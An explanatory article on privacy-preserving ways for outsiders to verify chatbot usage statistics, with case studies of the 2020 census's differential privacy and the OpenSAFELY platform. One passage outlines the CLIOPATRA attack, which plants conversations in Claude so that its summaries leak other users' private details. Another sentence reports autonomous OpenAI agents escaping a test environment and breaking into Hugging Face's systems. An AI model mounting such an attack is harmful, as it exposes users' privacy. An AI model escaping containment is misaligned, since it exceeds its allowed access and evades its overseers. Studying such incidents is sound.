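# Privacy-preserving query systems for outside study of deployed AI models

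## What a usage claim is, and four ways to query data one cannot see

A privacy-preserving query system lets a researcher get answers from a set of records without taking the records away, and often without seeing them. Statistics offices and health services use such systems because their records contain facts about people who never agreed to share them with outsiders. Companies that run AI chatbots now hold similar records in their conversation logs, which are the best record of what people do with chatbots. Almost nobody outside the companies can read these logs, so the public learns how people use chatbots largely from what the companies choose to publish.

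A usage claim is a statement about how people use a deployed AI system, such as the share of users who discuss a given subject. For example, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. It noted that some users fall into more than one group.

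Even small percentages of OpenAI's users amount to many people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, a newsletter column from the same week, calculates that of 800 million weekly users, 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million show signs of suicidal intent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies the 0.15% rate for suicidal intent to every conversational AI system in the United States, with an estimated 243 million weekly users by December 2025, which would mean some 365,000 Americans a week. This assumes that people behave alike on all the main chatbots, and OpenAI's share of users had meanwhile fallen from around 80% to around 60%. Any error in the original 0.15% carries over into the national estimate, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the count.

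### The parts of a usage claim

An outsider checking the 0.15% would have to know how it was produced. The population is the set of people or conversations the figure describes, in this case ChatGPT's users. The time window is "a given week", though OpenAI did not say in the post which week or whether it averaged over several. The sample is the set of records the company examined, and OpenAI did not give its size. The classifier is the procedure that decides whether a conversation counts, now often another language model with written instructions. The numerator is the number of people or messages the classifier picked out, and the denominator is the number the company divided it by.

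Usage figures are hard to compare when their denominators differ. OpenAI published two figures on suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages. One can't be converted directly into the other, because the numerators also differ. The figure for users covers explicit indicators, while the figure for messages covers explicit or implicit ones. A hospital-records study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, found psychosis made worse by AI in 0.013% of cases and described this as converging with OpenAI's 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The hospital's denominator was patients who already had a diagnosis of psychosis, so the closeness of its figure to OpenAI's share of messages could be accidental and is not evidence for either.

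The classifier leaves the most room for judgement. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports two estimates that differ 23-fold, although both use the same data and scoring model. A language model scored 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, on how central mental health was, whether the user sought help, whether clinical terms appeared and how severe the distress was. The conservative definition required an identifiable real person who was explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met it. The expansive definition required only that mental health come up at least peripherally, and 30,394 conversations (4.90%) met it.

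Their classifier also made mistakes. In a check against human reviewers on 370 conversations, it identified 87% of those about mental health and correctly excluded 95% of the rest. If it wrongly flagged 5% of irrelevant conversations across the whole collection, it would produce a figure near 4.90% even if nobody had discussed mental health. The expansive estimate therefore depends heavily on an error rate measured on a few hundred conversations.

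The problem gets worse for rarer events. In a footnote, OpenAI compared its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and said it tolerated some false alarms to catch more real cases. Suppose that 250,000 conversations contain 375 real cases, or 0.15%. A classifier that catches 300 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of the other conversations will flag 375 in total. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the others instead, it will flag 550, or 0.22%. Both versions classify more than 99.8% of all conversations correctly. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for the classifiers behind its prevalence figures. It does give an agreement rate of 71–77% among clinicians, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether the company had detected the right users.

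OpenAI also gave no earlier figure for comparison. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at the company, argued in a New York Times essay, republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that without one readers cannot tell whether things have improved. He asked for regular reports, perhaps every quarter. Those reports would need stable definitions, but OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods developed and that later measurements might not be comparable with these.

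### The usage data gap

Before OpenAI's post, Nicholas (2024) had called the shortage of such information the "use case information gap" in *Grounding AI Policy*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit. Nicholas argued that lawmakers had long lists of harms that chatbots could cause but no way to tell which ones were occurring. In one of Nicholas's examples, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering any election questions after outside testers found that leading chatbots gave wrong information about voting. Whether that did more good than harm depends on how many people had been asking Gemini about elections and what they had asked, which only Google knew.

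Nicholas proposed three remedies. Users could donate their own chat histories, though those who do may not be representative of all users. Companies could publish transparency reports about use, as OpenAI did in its October 2025 post, though a company that controls both the method and the wording can turn a report into marketing. Companies could also give researchers access to the logs, directly or through some intermediary technique. They have commercial as well as privacy reasons to resist this, because conversations can be used to train competing models. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley trained one for about $300 on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, and reported that it reached roughly 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as scored by GPT-4.

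Nicholas wrote a single paragraph on the techniques themselves, covering clean rooms, differential privacy and queries that a company runs for a researcher. Nicholas noted that no AI company was publicly known to have shared usage data with outsiders, so nobody had tried these methods on chatbot logs. Nicholas also wrote that company-held data would be free of the company bias that affects transparency reports. That is true if the researcher receives all the logs. But if a company prepares a clean room or runs the query itself, it again decides what the researcher gets, which can reintroduce the bias.

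### Four ways to ask

Suppose a researcher wants to check the 0.15% figure, and the data holder (the body that stores the records and controls access to them) agrees to help.

With differential privacy, the researcher asks for a count. The data holder computes the true count, works out the most any one person's data could have changed it, and adds a random number large enough to mask a change of that size. The researcher receives only the noisy count.

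"Secure enclave" has more than one meaning. In statistics and medicine it usually means a secure research environment, a locked room or remote desktop where approved researchers analyse data they cannot take away. The data holder vets the researcher and loads the records. The researcher writes and runs the analysis inside, then asks to take out a table of results. Before the table leaves, a staff member checks it for anything that might identify a person, which is called output checking. The clean rooms in Nicholas's paper are stricter, because the researcher can aggregate the raw records but cannot read them.

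Computer engineers use "enclave" for a protected area of a processor, also known as a trusted execution environment and called a hardware enclave here. Records enter it encrypted, and a program inside decrypts and analyses them. The enclave is meant to prevent the machine's operator from looking in or interfering. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. A research environment, the other kind of enclave, protects the data from the visiting researcher, while a hardware enclave protects the computation from whoever operates the machine, who may be the data holder.

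With submitted code, the researcher never has direct access to the real records. The researcher writes an analysis program using a description of the records, or a batch of invented ones, and sends it to the data holder. The data holder's staff read the program, run it on the real records, check the output and send it back. Many papers call this remote code execution, a term security engineers also use for a type of attack.

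In a query on behalf, the researcher sends only a question. The data holder's staff or tools choose the records and the classifier, do the counting and return the result. Anthropic has run a pilot along these lines, in which outside researchers study the use of its Claude models.

| Arrangement | Who sees the records | Who runs the computation | Who releases the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Data holder | Data holder | Data holder, after adding noise |
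| Secure research environment | Data holder and approved researcher (in a clean room, the researcher sees only aggregates) | Researcher, on controlled machines | Data holder or the environment's operator, after output checking |
| Hardware enclave | The program inside, plus anyone who held the records before they went in | The attested program | The program, to whomever its code specifies |
| Submitted code | Data holder | Data holder, using the researcher's program | Data holder, after output checking |
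| Query on behalf | Data holder | Data holder, using its own program | Data holder |

A data holder can combine these methods, for instance by adding differential-privacy noise to the results of submitted code or by running a noisy query inside a hardware enclave. The data holder still supplies the records in every combination.

### How the noise works

Differential privacy has an exact definition. Let M be the whole procedure, random noise included, that turns a dataset into a published answer. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data. M satisfies differential privacy with privacy budget ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

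Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The inequality must hold with D and D′ in either order. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so adding or removing one person's data can make any answer at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and the published answer reveals almost nothing about whether that person is in the data. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise.

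The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to satisfy the inequality for a count. The data holder first finds the sensitivity Δ, the most that one person's data can change the true answer f(D). It then publishes f(D) + X, where X is a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε and density (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b). Removing one person's data shifts the distribution of the published value by at most Δ, which changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b.

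Suppose again that a classifier flags 375 conversations in a sample of 250,000, but that each conversation now comes from a different user. One person can change the count by at most 1, so Δ = 1, and at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The researcher might receive 374 or 377. The count would also vary between random samples of this size, with a standard deviation of √(250,000 × 0.0015 × 0.9985), or about 19.35. Adding the privacy noise raises the combined standard deviation only to 19.40. For a question of this size, then, a company cannot plausibly claim that privacy noise would ruin the answer.

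This result assumes that each user contributes only one conversation to the count. If one user could contribute up to 20, Δ would be 20 and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 28, more than the sampling error above. Data holders can avoid this by capping each person's contribution or by counting users instead of conversations.

The noise distorts counts of small groups much more. Suppose a researcher asks about one small town, and the classifier flags five people there. The noise still has a standard deviation of 1.4, but that is now 28% of the count, and there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that the reported number is three or fewer, or seven or more. If the five are a full count rather than a sample, the privacy noise is the main source of uncertainty apart from the classifier's mistakes. Differential privacy therefore works very well for measuring how common something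 is among all users, but badly for measuring how common it is among speakers of a minority language in one region. People in such small groups are often the ones a researcher worries about.

The guarantee also weakens for groups, because it limits what an answer can reveal about one person. If the data of five family members appear or disappear together, the limit rises from e^ε to e^(5ε), or from about 2.7 to about 148 at ε = 1. An observer could therefore learn a good deal more about whether the family as a whole is in the data than the single-person limit suggests.

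Repeating a question also weakens the protection, because someone who asked it a thousand times, with fresh noise each time, could average the noise away. Data holders therefore add the ε of each answer to a running total and stop answering when the total reaches a limit. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 add as much to the total as one at ε = 1.

### The prying researcher and the dishonest data holder

The designers of most of these systems were worried about researchers who might use their access to learn a named person's secrets. Official thinking about AI has mostly had the same focus. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), lists the main risks of outside access as legal liability for researchers, loss of security and trade secrets for companies, and loss of privacy for the people in the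 data. It does not list the risk that a company might mislead the researcher. It concludes that companies need to vet researchers and to monitor and limit their access.

The danger from researchers is real. Anthropic's pilot uses a tool that sorts conversations into clusters and publishes summaries of them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack on this tool in which an attacker plants conversations in Claude so that the summaries reveal other users' private details. The attack might require millions of planted conversations. An outside privacy audit that Anthropic commissioned had failed to identify any user, but the paper points out that the audit did not consider this kind of attacker.

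Protections against a prying researcher do little to stop a dishonest data holder, and some make the dishonesty harder to detect. The inequality above holds for any dataset D, including one from which the company has removed its most embarrassing conversations. A research environment that stops visitors from copying records also stops them from showing those records to anyone else for a second opinion. And where the noise changes from one run to the next, two slightly different answers to the same question are not evidence of tampering.

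Suppose the true count is 375 flagged conversations in 250,000 and the company would like a lower one. If it deletes 100 of the flagged conversations before the query runs, the share drops from 0.15% to 0.11%, and the noise, the output checking and the attestation will all work correctly on the remaining records. The researcher lacks any assurance of completeness, meaning that the queried dataset contains every record the holder says it contains.

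The company could also narrow the population. It might give the researcher data only from adults, or only from conversations in English, and let the published summary refer to "users" in general. Some gaps aren't deliberate. Nicholas mentions that many chatbot services let some business customers choose to have no data retained, so there are no logs of those conversations to query. A researcher who doesn't know about an exclusion will misread the denominator whether or not the exclusion was deliberate.

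A company can pick a convenient classifier without making a false statement. McBain and colleagues found their 23-fold gap between two defensible definitions, and they presented both. A company could instead try ten definitions in private and publish only the one that gave the lowest figure, with an accurate description of how it worked.

A cruder method is to alter the answer, so that the query returns 375 and the company reports 275. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a similar deception in AI audits, where an auditor asks for a model's response to one input and the developer hands over its response to another. They trained 1,500 small models to test how an auditor might detect this, and found that access to the model's inner layers was decisive, mattering more than extra queries or computing power. In a study of usage, the closest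 equivalent to those inner layers is the conversations themselves, which the privacy protections are designed to withhold.

A company can change the product while a study is under way, and may have good reasons to. OpenAI published its estimates along with an update to ChatGPT's default model. It had also widened access to crisis hotlines, begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. Any of these changes might alter what users write. If the measured rate fell afterward, it could mean that fewer users were in distress, or that the same users had stopped talking to ChatGPT about it. Google's decision to have Gemini decline election questions would have similarly affected any study of election queries in progress at the time.

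The company can refuse questions, with an exhausted privacy budget as a respectable reason, or it can limit outsiders to questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions, all agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

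OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information from their report, which raises the last of the moves, blocking publication. In 2024, Nicholas had warned against access agreements that give a company final approval over research before publication. He recommended public criteria for accepting projects, no non-disclosure agreements covering findings, and neutral third parties to choose the researchers. Such rules can help against refusals and censorship because researchers notice them, but a researcher would not notice a deleted record or an altered count.

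## The 2020 US census: published statistics with measured noise

The US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy in the 2020 census is one of the largest applications of the method so far. As Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) point out in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, census counts determine how many House seats each state gets, states use them to draw legislative districts, and they guide the allocation of at least $675 billion of federal money a year. The law requires the Bureau to keep each person's answers confidential. The Bureau collected the records, added the noise and published the results, so the public had to trust it at every step.

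### Why the Bureau changed its method

From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied largely on swapping, or exchanging some households' records between areas. It kept secret how it did so, because publishing the details would have weakened the protection. The published tables were still very detailed, and anyone can treat their totals as simultaneous equations.

Published totals can reveal a figure for a single firm, as shown by this example adapted from one by Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, and other researchers in Dwork's *An American privacy emergency* (2026). A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. No table gives a figure for a single firm, but the tables show that South Bend's two firms employ 14 people, that the two breweries employ 16, and that the county's two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the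 South Bend bottler, employ 18. Adding 16 and 18 counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting South Bend's 14 leaves 20, so the North Bend brewery has 10 employees.

The Bureau attacked its own 2010 census tables in the same way. Its staff used the published totals to work out individual records, each with a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They matched these records to named people in other databases, then checked the matches against the confidential answers. According to *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the new method's effects on redistricting, they reconstructed the answers of tens of millions of people and correctly identified those people. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) reports that the Bureau had already concluded in 2017 that its older protections would not withstand known attacks.

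Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, demographers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau had not compared its match rate with what guesswork would achieve. A block of a hundred people may contain a 34-year-old woman, so an invented record of one will often match somebody. Their simulation suggested that chance would produce most of the matches the Bureau had reported. Bureau researchers later answered with a narrower test, restricted to blocks they could show they had reconstructed perfectly. The test focused on people who differed from most of their neighbours, because guesswork does badly on them when the best guess is the local majority. The researchers inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people and were right about 95% of the time.

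The objection weakens the original headline figure much more than it weakens this later result. But only the Bureau could count the correct matches, because that required the confidential records, so its critics had to argue from simulations.

### How TopDown works

The Bureau's TopDown algorithm works through six levels of geography: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. Nearly 5.9 million blocks could have had residents in 2020. For the redistricting file, the algorithm sorts people into 2,016 categories, which combine type of residence, voting age, Hispanic origin and race.

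The program first takes noisy measurements at every level. Some are broad, such as a county's total population, and others cover all 2,016 categories. The program adds a random whole number to each count. This number is drawn from the discrete Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution that produces fewer extreme values than the one the Bureau had tried before.

The noisy counts for a state's counties may not add up to the state's count, and a group with no members may have a count of −3. The program therefore makes a second pass from the top down. It finds the non-negative numbers that best fit the national measurements, rounds them to whole numbers and holds them constant. It then fits the state counts so that they add up to the national counts, the county counts so that they add up to their state's, and so on down to the blocks.

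Suppose a state has exactly 1,000 residents, 700 in one county and 300 in another. The noisy counts are 706 and 291, which add up to 997. If the program gives both counts equal weight, it adds 1.5 to each to bring the total to 1,000, then rounds 707.5 and 292.5 to whole numbers such as 707 and 293. The final errors depend on both the noise and the adjustment.

The Bureau left three kinds of figures exact: the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block, such as prisons and dormitories. It kept the state totals exact because they determine how many House seats each state gets. The housing figures were already largely public, because the Bureau shares them with local governments when it updates its address list. The Bureau still added noise to the number of people living in a given prison or apartment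 building.

### The budget and the errors

The final privacy budget for the redistricting file was ρ = 2.63. Rho belongs to a variant of differential privacy that suits Gaussian noise, and it corresponds to a range of ε values, each with a small probability δ that the limit fails. The usual conversion is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)). With δ at one in ten billion, it gives an ε of about 18.2. (The Bureau's public summaries gave 19.61, because they converted the budgets for people and housing units separately and added them.)

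An ε of 18.2 allows one person's true answers to change the probability of a given output by a factor of about 80 million. This is very weak protection, but a privacy loss that large would take an extremely unlucky draw of the noise. With Gaussian noise, the average loss is at most ρ, a factor of about 14, even for an attacker who combines every measurement behind the file. Abowd and colleagues warn that a single pair of ε and δ gives a very incomplete picture. Their accounting also leaves out whatever the exact totals reveal.

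The budget determines the size of the noise. Changing one person's answers alters at most two counts in a set by one each, as when that person moves from one county's total to another's. The noise in each count then has a standard deviation of 1/√ρ, where ρ is the part of the budget that the Bureau allocates to that set of counts. Abowd and colleagues give the allocation for an April 2021 test release, which had a budget of 1.05 for records of people. County totals received about 2.5% of this, or 0.027, so the noise in a county's population had a standard deviation of about six people, which is more than 1% of a county of 500 but less than 0.01% of a county of 100,000.

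The table shows each level's share of that test budget and the least noise the Bureau could have added if it had used the whole share on one set of counts. The Bureau divided each share among several sets, so the actual noise was larger.

| Level | Share of the budget for people, April 2021 | Smallest possible standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5.0% | 4.4 people |
| State | 14.9% | 2.5 people |
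| County | 7.6% | 3.5 people |
| Tract | 5.0% | 4.4 people |
| Block group | 16.8% | 2.4 people |
| Block | 50.7% | 1.4 people |

These are errors before adjustment. The final state populations have no error from noise, because the program restores the exact totals. Blocks received half the budget, but an error of two or three people is still large in a block of twenty. The final budget was about 2.4 times that of the April test, so errors in the published file should generally be smaller than these.

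The Bureau also set an accuracy target for redistricting. In towns, reservations and similar areas with at least 500 people, it wanted the share of the largest racial or ethnic group to fall within five percentage points of the original figure at least 95% of the time. The Bureau ran the April version 25 times on 2010 data and confirmed that this version met the target.

### Small places and voting districts

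The requirement that no count be negative caused the Bureau's hardest technical problem. Random noise averages out to zero, but if negative results are replaced with zero, the errors left in empty categories are all positive. If a block's 2,016 categories were nearly all empty and each received noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, this would add more than 1,000 imaginary people. TopDown avoids this by estimating the totals first and making the detailed counts add up to them. Any people it adds to empty categories must then be subtracted from populated ones, so it tends to overcount small groups and undercount large ones.

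A Harvard team including Christopher Kenny and Shiro Kuriwaki found such a pattern in the April 2021 test data. The counts for racially and politically mixed precincts tended to be too low, and the team warned that this could bias the drawing of districts. *Census TopDown*, which worked mainly with reconstructed 2010 data from Texas, found that mapmakers could still draw districts of nearly equal population and detect racially polarised voting. Both findings can be true because random errors partly cancel when many blocks are combined into a district, but errors in one direction do not.

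The Bureau raised the budget after the April test, partly to meet demands for accuracy in uses other than redistricting. It had also changed the program's internal geography, because the count for a place that cuts across the program's geographic units combines the noise from every piece. The Navajo Nation, for example, covers parts of many counties in three states. TopDown therefore separates tribal areas from the rest of each state before it measures anything, and it regroups blocks to follow town boundaries more closely.

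Abowd and colleagues reply that bias affects any method, including swapping, that can turn a zero into a positive number but never allows a negative one. Users of swapped data could not measure how much swapping had distorted it, because the Bureau kept the swapping rates secret. That is a strong argument for published noise, but it doesn't help a village that needs an accurate count. The program also processes counts of people and homes separately, so dividing one noisy figure by the other gives an unreliable average household size in thinly populated areas.

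### The 2026 ban

In 2025 the technical dispute became part of a political fight over the census. In August the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, now the White House budget director, published a brief against the method. According to Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*, one of the brief's three objections was that the noise protected noncitizens, because nobody could work out an individual's status even if the census asked about citizenship. In October, *Senator Banks Calls for Investigation into 2020 Census Miscounts and Data Integrity* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025) listed the method among the problems of a census whose errors might have shifted House seats to Democrats. The noise cannot have shifted any seats, because the Bureau did not add it to the published state totals.

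On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce issued *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, which prohibits the Bureau from using noise in any statistical product. The Bureau must now prefer coarsening, which means rounding figures or grouping them into broader categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. Its leaders read the order as also banning swapping, so they cannot return to the 2010 method. In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen describe the result as closer to the standards of the 1980 census.

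The order does not change the published 2020 data. For 2030, the U.S. Census Bureau plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027 and acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups (*Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that this could affect new data for redistricting. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) notes that noise had allowed the Bureau to publish more about small places.

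The order's defenders reasonably argue that users can see coarsening and missing figures more easily than noise. Hart (2026) reports this argument in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, and Bureau leaders discussed it with statisticians in August. But coarsening does not remove the danger in the brewery example, where every published figure already combined two firms. Separately, Hart objected that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a policy choice about acceptable risk.

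### What outsiders could check

The Bureau released the program's production code, technical documents and a series of demonstration files based on the 2010 census, according to a slide in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023). Researchers could read how the program handled each step and compare the demonstration files with the 2010 tables. But those tables contained records swapped for privacy, so part of any difference came from the swapping. In 2023 the Bureau also released the noisy measurement files, which hold the counts after noise was added but before they were adjusted. These files contain odd results such as negative populations, but they don't have the bias that the adjustment introduces, and anyone who knows the noise distribution can calculate their uncertainty.

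Nobody outside the Bureau could repeat the final run, because that would require the confidential records and the random numbers. The Bureau has to keep both secret, since anyone who knew the random numbers could subtract the noise from the published statistics. Outsiders can see from the published code what the program does, but they can't confirm that the Bureau ran that version on the complete file. The system archives its source code and settings for every run, which would help an official inspector with access. Cryptographers have since designed ways for a data holder to prove that it added its noise honestly.

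Even a perfect proof of that kind would cover only what happened after the Bureau finished its count. TopDown starts from an edited file in which staff have filled gaps and resolved contradictions, and the Bureau measures the program's accuracy against that file. If census takers missed a household, TopDown would carry the mistake into the published tables, and the noise would not reveal it.

A lawsuit in Florida concerns this earlier stage. The plaintiffs say the 2020 census undercounted the state and cost it two House seats, as the Associated Press reported in *GOP effort to add House seats in Florida through census lawsuit* (2026). A federal court dismissed the case in February because it was filed too late, and ruled against the plaintiffs again in July after they amended their complaint. They appealed to the Supreme Court, where the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees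 to Affirm* treats the case as a dispute about imputation, which uses statistics to fill in people whom census takers failed to reach. The Court had allowed limited imputation in 2002. The noise settings could not help a judge decide whether the Bureau had imputed too many or too few people.

### Publishing once or answering questions

The Census Bureau chose which statistics to publish, divided a fixed privacy-loss budget among them and released the same tables to everyone, so it could not answer critics differently from other users. But researchers could not submit their own questions, and those who needed a statistic that was not in the tables had to rely on the published ones.

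An interactive system lets researchers choose their own questions. One common form is the validation server, where researchers develop an analysis on public or invented data and the server then runs it on the confidential records. Panavas, Snoke and colleagues (2024) found in *But Can You Use It?* that no government body had yet deployed an interactive query system with formal privacy guarantees. One obstacle is that analysts explore data before they settle on a question, and under differential privacy every look uses up some of the privacy budget. Error messages can also reveal confidential information. If a regression fails because a category has no members, the researcher learns that the category is empty, so a strict system would have to avoid such errors or sometimes return them at random.

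The US tax agency, the IRS, is developing a simpler arrangement. *A Secure Query System to Improve Access to Individual Income Tax Data* (O'Hara, Straus and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a state agency or nonprofit submits a list of people, such as everyone who completed a training course. IRS staff match the list to tax records and return tables in a format fixed in advance, with Georgetown University as intermediary. This is a query on behalf, because the IRS does all the processing. Unlike someone studying chatbot logs, the client knows exactly whom it put on the list. If the tables report how many people the IRS matched, an unexpectedly low number would show that something was missing.

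### The honest curator

Abowd and colleagues call the census arrangement the trusted-curator model, in which one body sees all the true answers and everyone relies on it to handle them properly. Alternatively, people can add noise to their own answers before submitting them, for instance by answering truthfully only with a set probability. The curator then never learns the truth about anyone, but the results are much less accurate for the same level of privacy. This method would not suit a chatbot company, which needs to read a message to answer it.

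An AI company that published usage statistics the way the Bureau does would therefore ask for the same trust. Publishing its code, its privacy budget and the exact distribution of its noise would help researchers judge how much the noise might have changed a figure such as OpenAI's 0.15%, but it would not help them judge whether the company had counted the right conversations.

Coarsening would make it slightly harder for a dishonest company to hide tampering. If the company rounds every count to the nearest hundred by a fixed rule, the same question about the same records always produces the same answer, so it would have to explain any change. If it instead added fresh noise to each answer, it could blame a small change on the noise. But coarsening wouldn't reveal that a company had deleted the records before the first query, because the wrong answer would be the same every time.

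The census count can also be checked against other sources. Local governments review the address list and can compare the exact number of homes in a block with the homes they know about, and the Bureau runs a separate survey after each census to estimate whom it missed. An AI company could publish an exact total of its conversations for a given week, but outsiders would have no independent record to compare it with.

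## OpenSAFELY: researchers' code run inside health record systems

OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying the medical records of patients in England, lets approved researchers write their own analyses, whereas users of the 2020 census tables were limited to the statistics the Census Bureau chose to publish. The researchers never see a patient's record. A team at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science built the platform with the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine in 2020 to study COVID-19. It uses the records of general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who are most patients' first contact with the health service.

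Removing names and addresses from such detailed records does little to hide patients' identities. OpenSAFELY explains in its technical description that someone with access to the records could find a celebrity's entire medical history by searching for publicly known facts. The platform therefore leaves the records in the data centres of the two largest GP software suppliers, TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), and sends researchers' code there.

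### From dummy data to a released table

Researchers first apply to NHS England, which runs the health service in England and decides who may use the platform. They then write a dataset definition, a short program that specifies which patients to include and what to extract about each one. The software generates random dummy data to match (Bennett Institute, *What is OpenSAFELY*, 2020). If the definition asks for each patient's age and last blood pressure reading, the researcher gets a table of invented patients with random ages and readings, and uses it to write and test the statistical analysis.

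When the program runs without errors, the researcher submits it as a job. The platform sends it into the data centre and runs it on the real records, first producing a dataset with one row per patient. In an example from the Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026), a patient's three prescriptions for atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, become a single row with the first date, the last date and a count of three. The researcher must write code that specifies how events become a variable, so anyone who reads the code can dispute the choice.

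The researcher can view the resulting tables and graphs only inside a secure viewer, and must ask permission to take any out. At least two trained people check each file for anything that could reveal information about an individual. They approve the file, reject it or ask for changes, usually within a week. Even after a file is approved, the researcher may share the results only with close collaborators until NHS England approves publication.

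Dummy data has the right columns but not the oddities of real records. A program can run without errors on dummy data and still give nonsense on the real records if some surgeries enter weights in the wrong units. At a meeting reported in the RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023), someone objected that researchers need to look at individual events to judge how good the data are. Researchers can partly make up for not seeing those events by writing checks into their code, such as a count of impossible values, but only for problems they anticipate.

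### What the public log shows

OpenSAFELY publishes a log of every request to run code on patient records. The log shows who made each request and when, but doesn't include the results. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code, including each version that researchers ran. Researchers may keep the code private while they work, but must release it when they share their results. If they never finish, they must release it within 12 months of running any code on real records.

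Such a log is useful because researchers can mislead readers by leaving out analyses. Suppose someone tests 20 drugs that have no effect on COVID-19, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one drug will appear to work. A paper about that drug alone might look convincing, but a reader who checks the log and the code would find the other 19 analyses.

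Repeated jobs aren't proof of misconduct, because researchers also rerun code to fix mistakes. Comparing the versions of the code helps a reader see whether a researcher corrected a typing error or changed the definition of a COVID-19 death after seeing the first results.

The log also records abandoned work. OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site* guide tells researchers who drop a project to give their reasons and briefly report any results. Even if their explanation is misleading, they can't remove the record that the jobs ran.

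### Seventeen million patients

The first large study on the platform showed that it could support serious research. Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, linked the GP records of 17,278,392 adults to death certificates and followed them from February 1 to May 6, 2020, during which 10,926 died with COVID-19. Only two of the researchers ran code on the platform, and no individual record left TPP's systems.

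Age was the strongest risk factor for death from COVID-19. After adjustment for other factors, people aged 80 or over died at about 20 times the rate of people in their fifties. The rate was 59% higher for men than for women, and 79% higher in the most deprived fifth of areas than in the least deprived. It was 48% higher for Black people and 45% higher for South Asian people than for white people, and existing illness and deprivation explained only a small part of the excess.

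The study's results on smoking show how much a defensible choice of method can change a finding. When the team adjusted for every risk factor, current smokers appeared to die at 0.89 times the rate of people who had never smoked, as if smoking protected them. This was largely because adjusting for chronic lung disease, which smoking can cause, removed part of the harm being measured. When the team adjusted only for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, the ratio was 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.18. The team published both figures and its code, and said that it had run the second analysis after seeing the first.

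They could also describe what was missing. The study covered only practices that used TPP's software. These practices had about 40% of England's patients but made up only 17% of the practices in London, where many of the early cases were. Ethnicity was missing for 26% of the adults. The team also compared the rates of common diseases in the data with the rates they expected, which could have exposed a large gap in the records.

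### The platform in 2026

By spring 2026, analysts from 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects and published over 100 outputs, according to OpenSAFELY. Until that year they could study only COVID-19. A 2025 ministerial direction allowed a pilot on any health topic, and NHS England opened applications in February 2026, charging £25,000 per project, as the Bennett Institute announced in *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). OpenSAFELY (2026) reported in the January minutes of its oversight group that more than 80% of GP practices had agreed to take part. But at that point researchers could not use the records held by Optum, because Optum and NHS England had not settled the funding.

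The team has also begun to use the software elsewhere. According to the January minutes, one pilot uses data from ten English schools, and another is in a US data centre with the researchers behind the Global Burden of Disease study.

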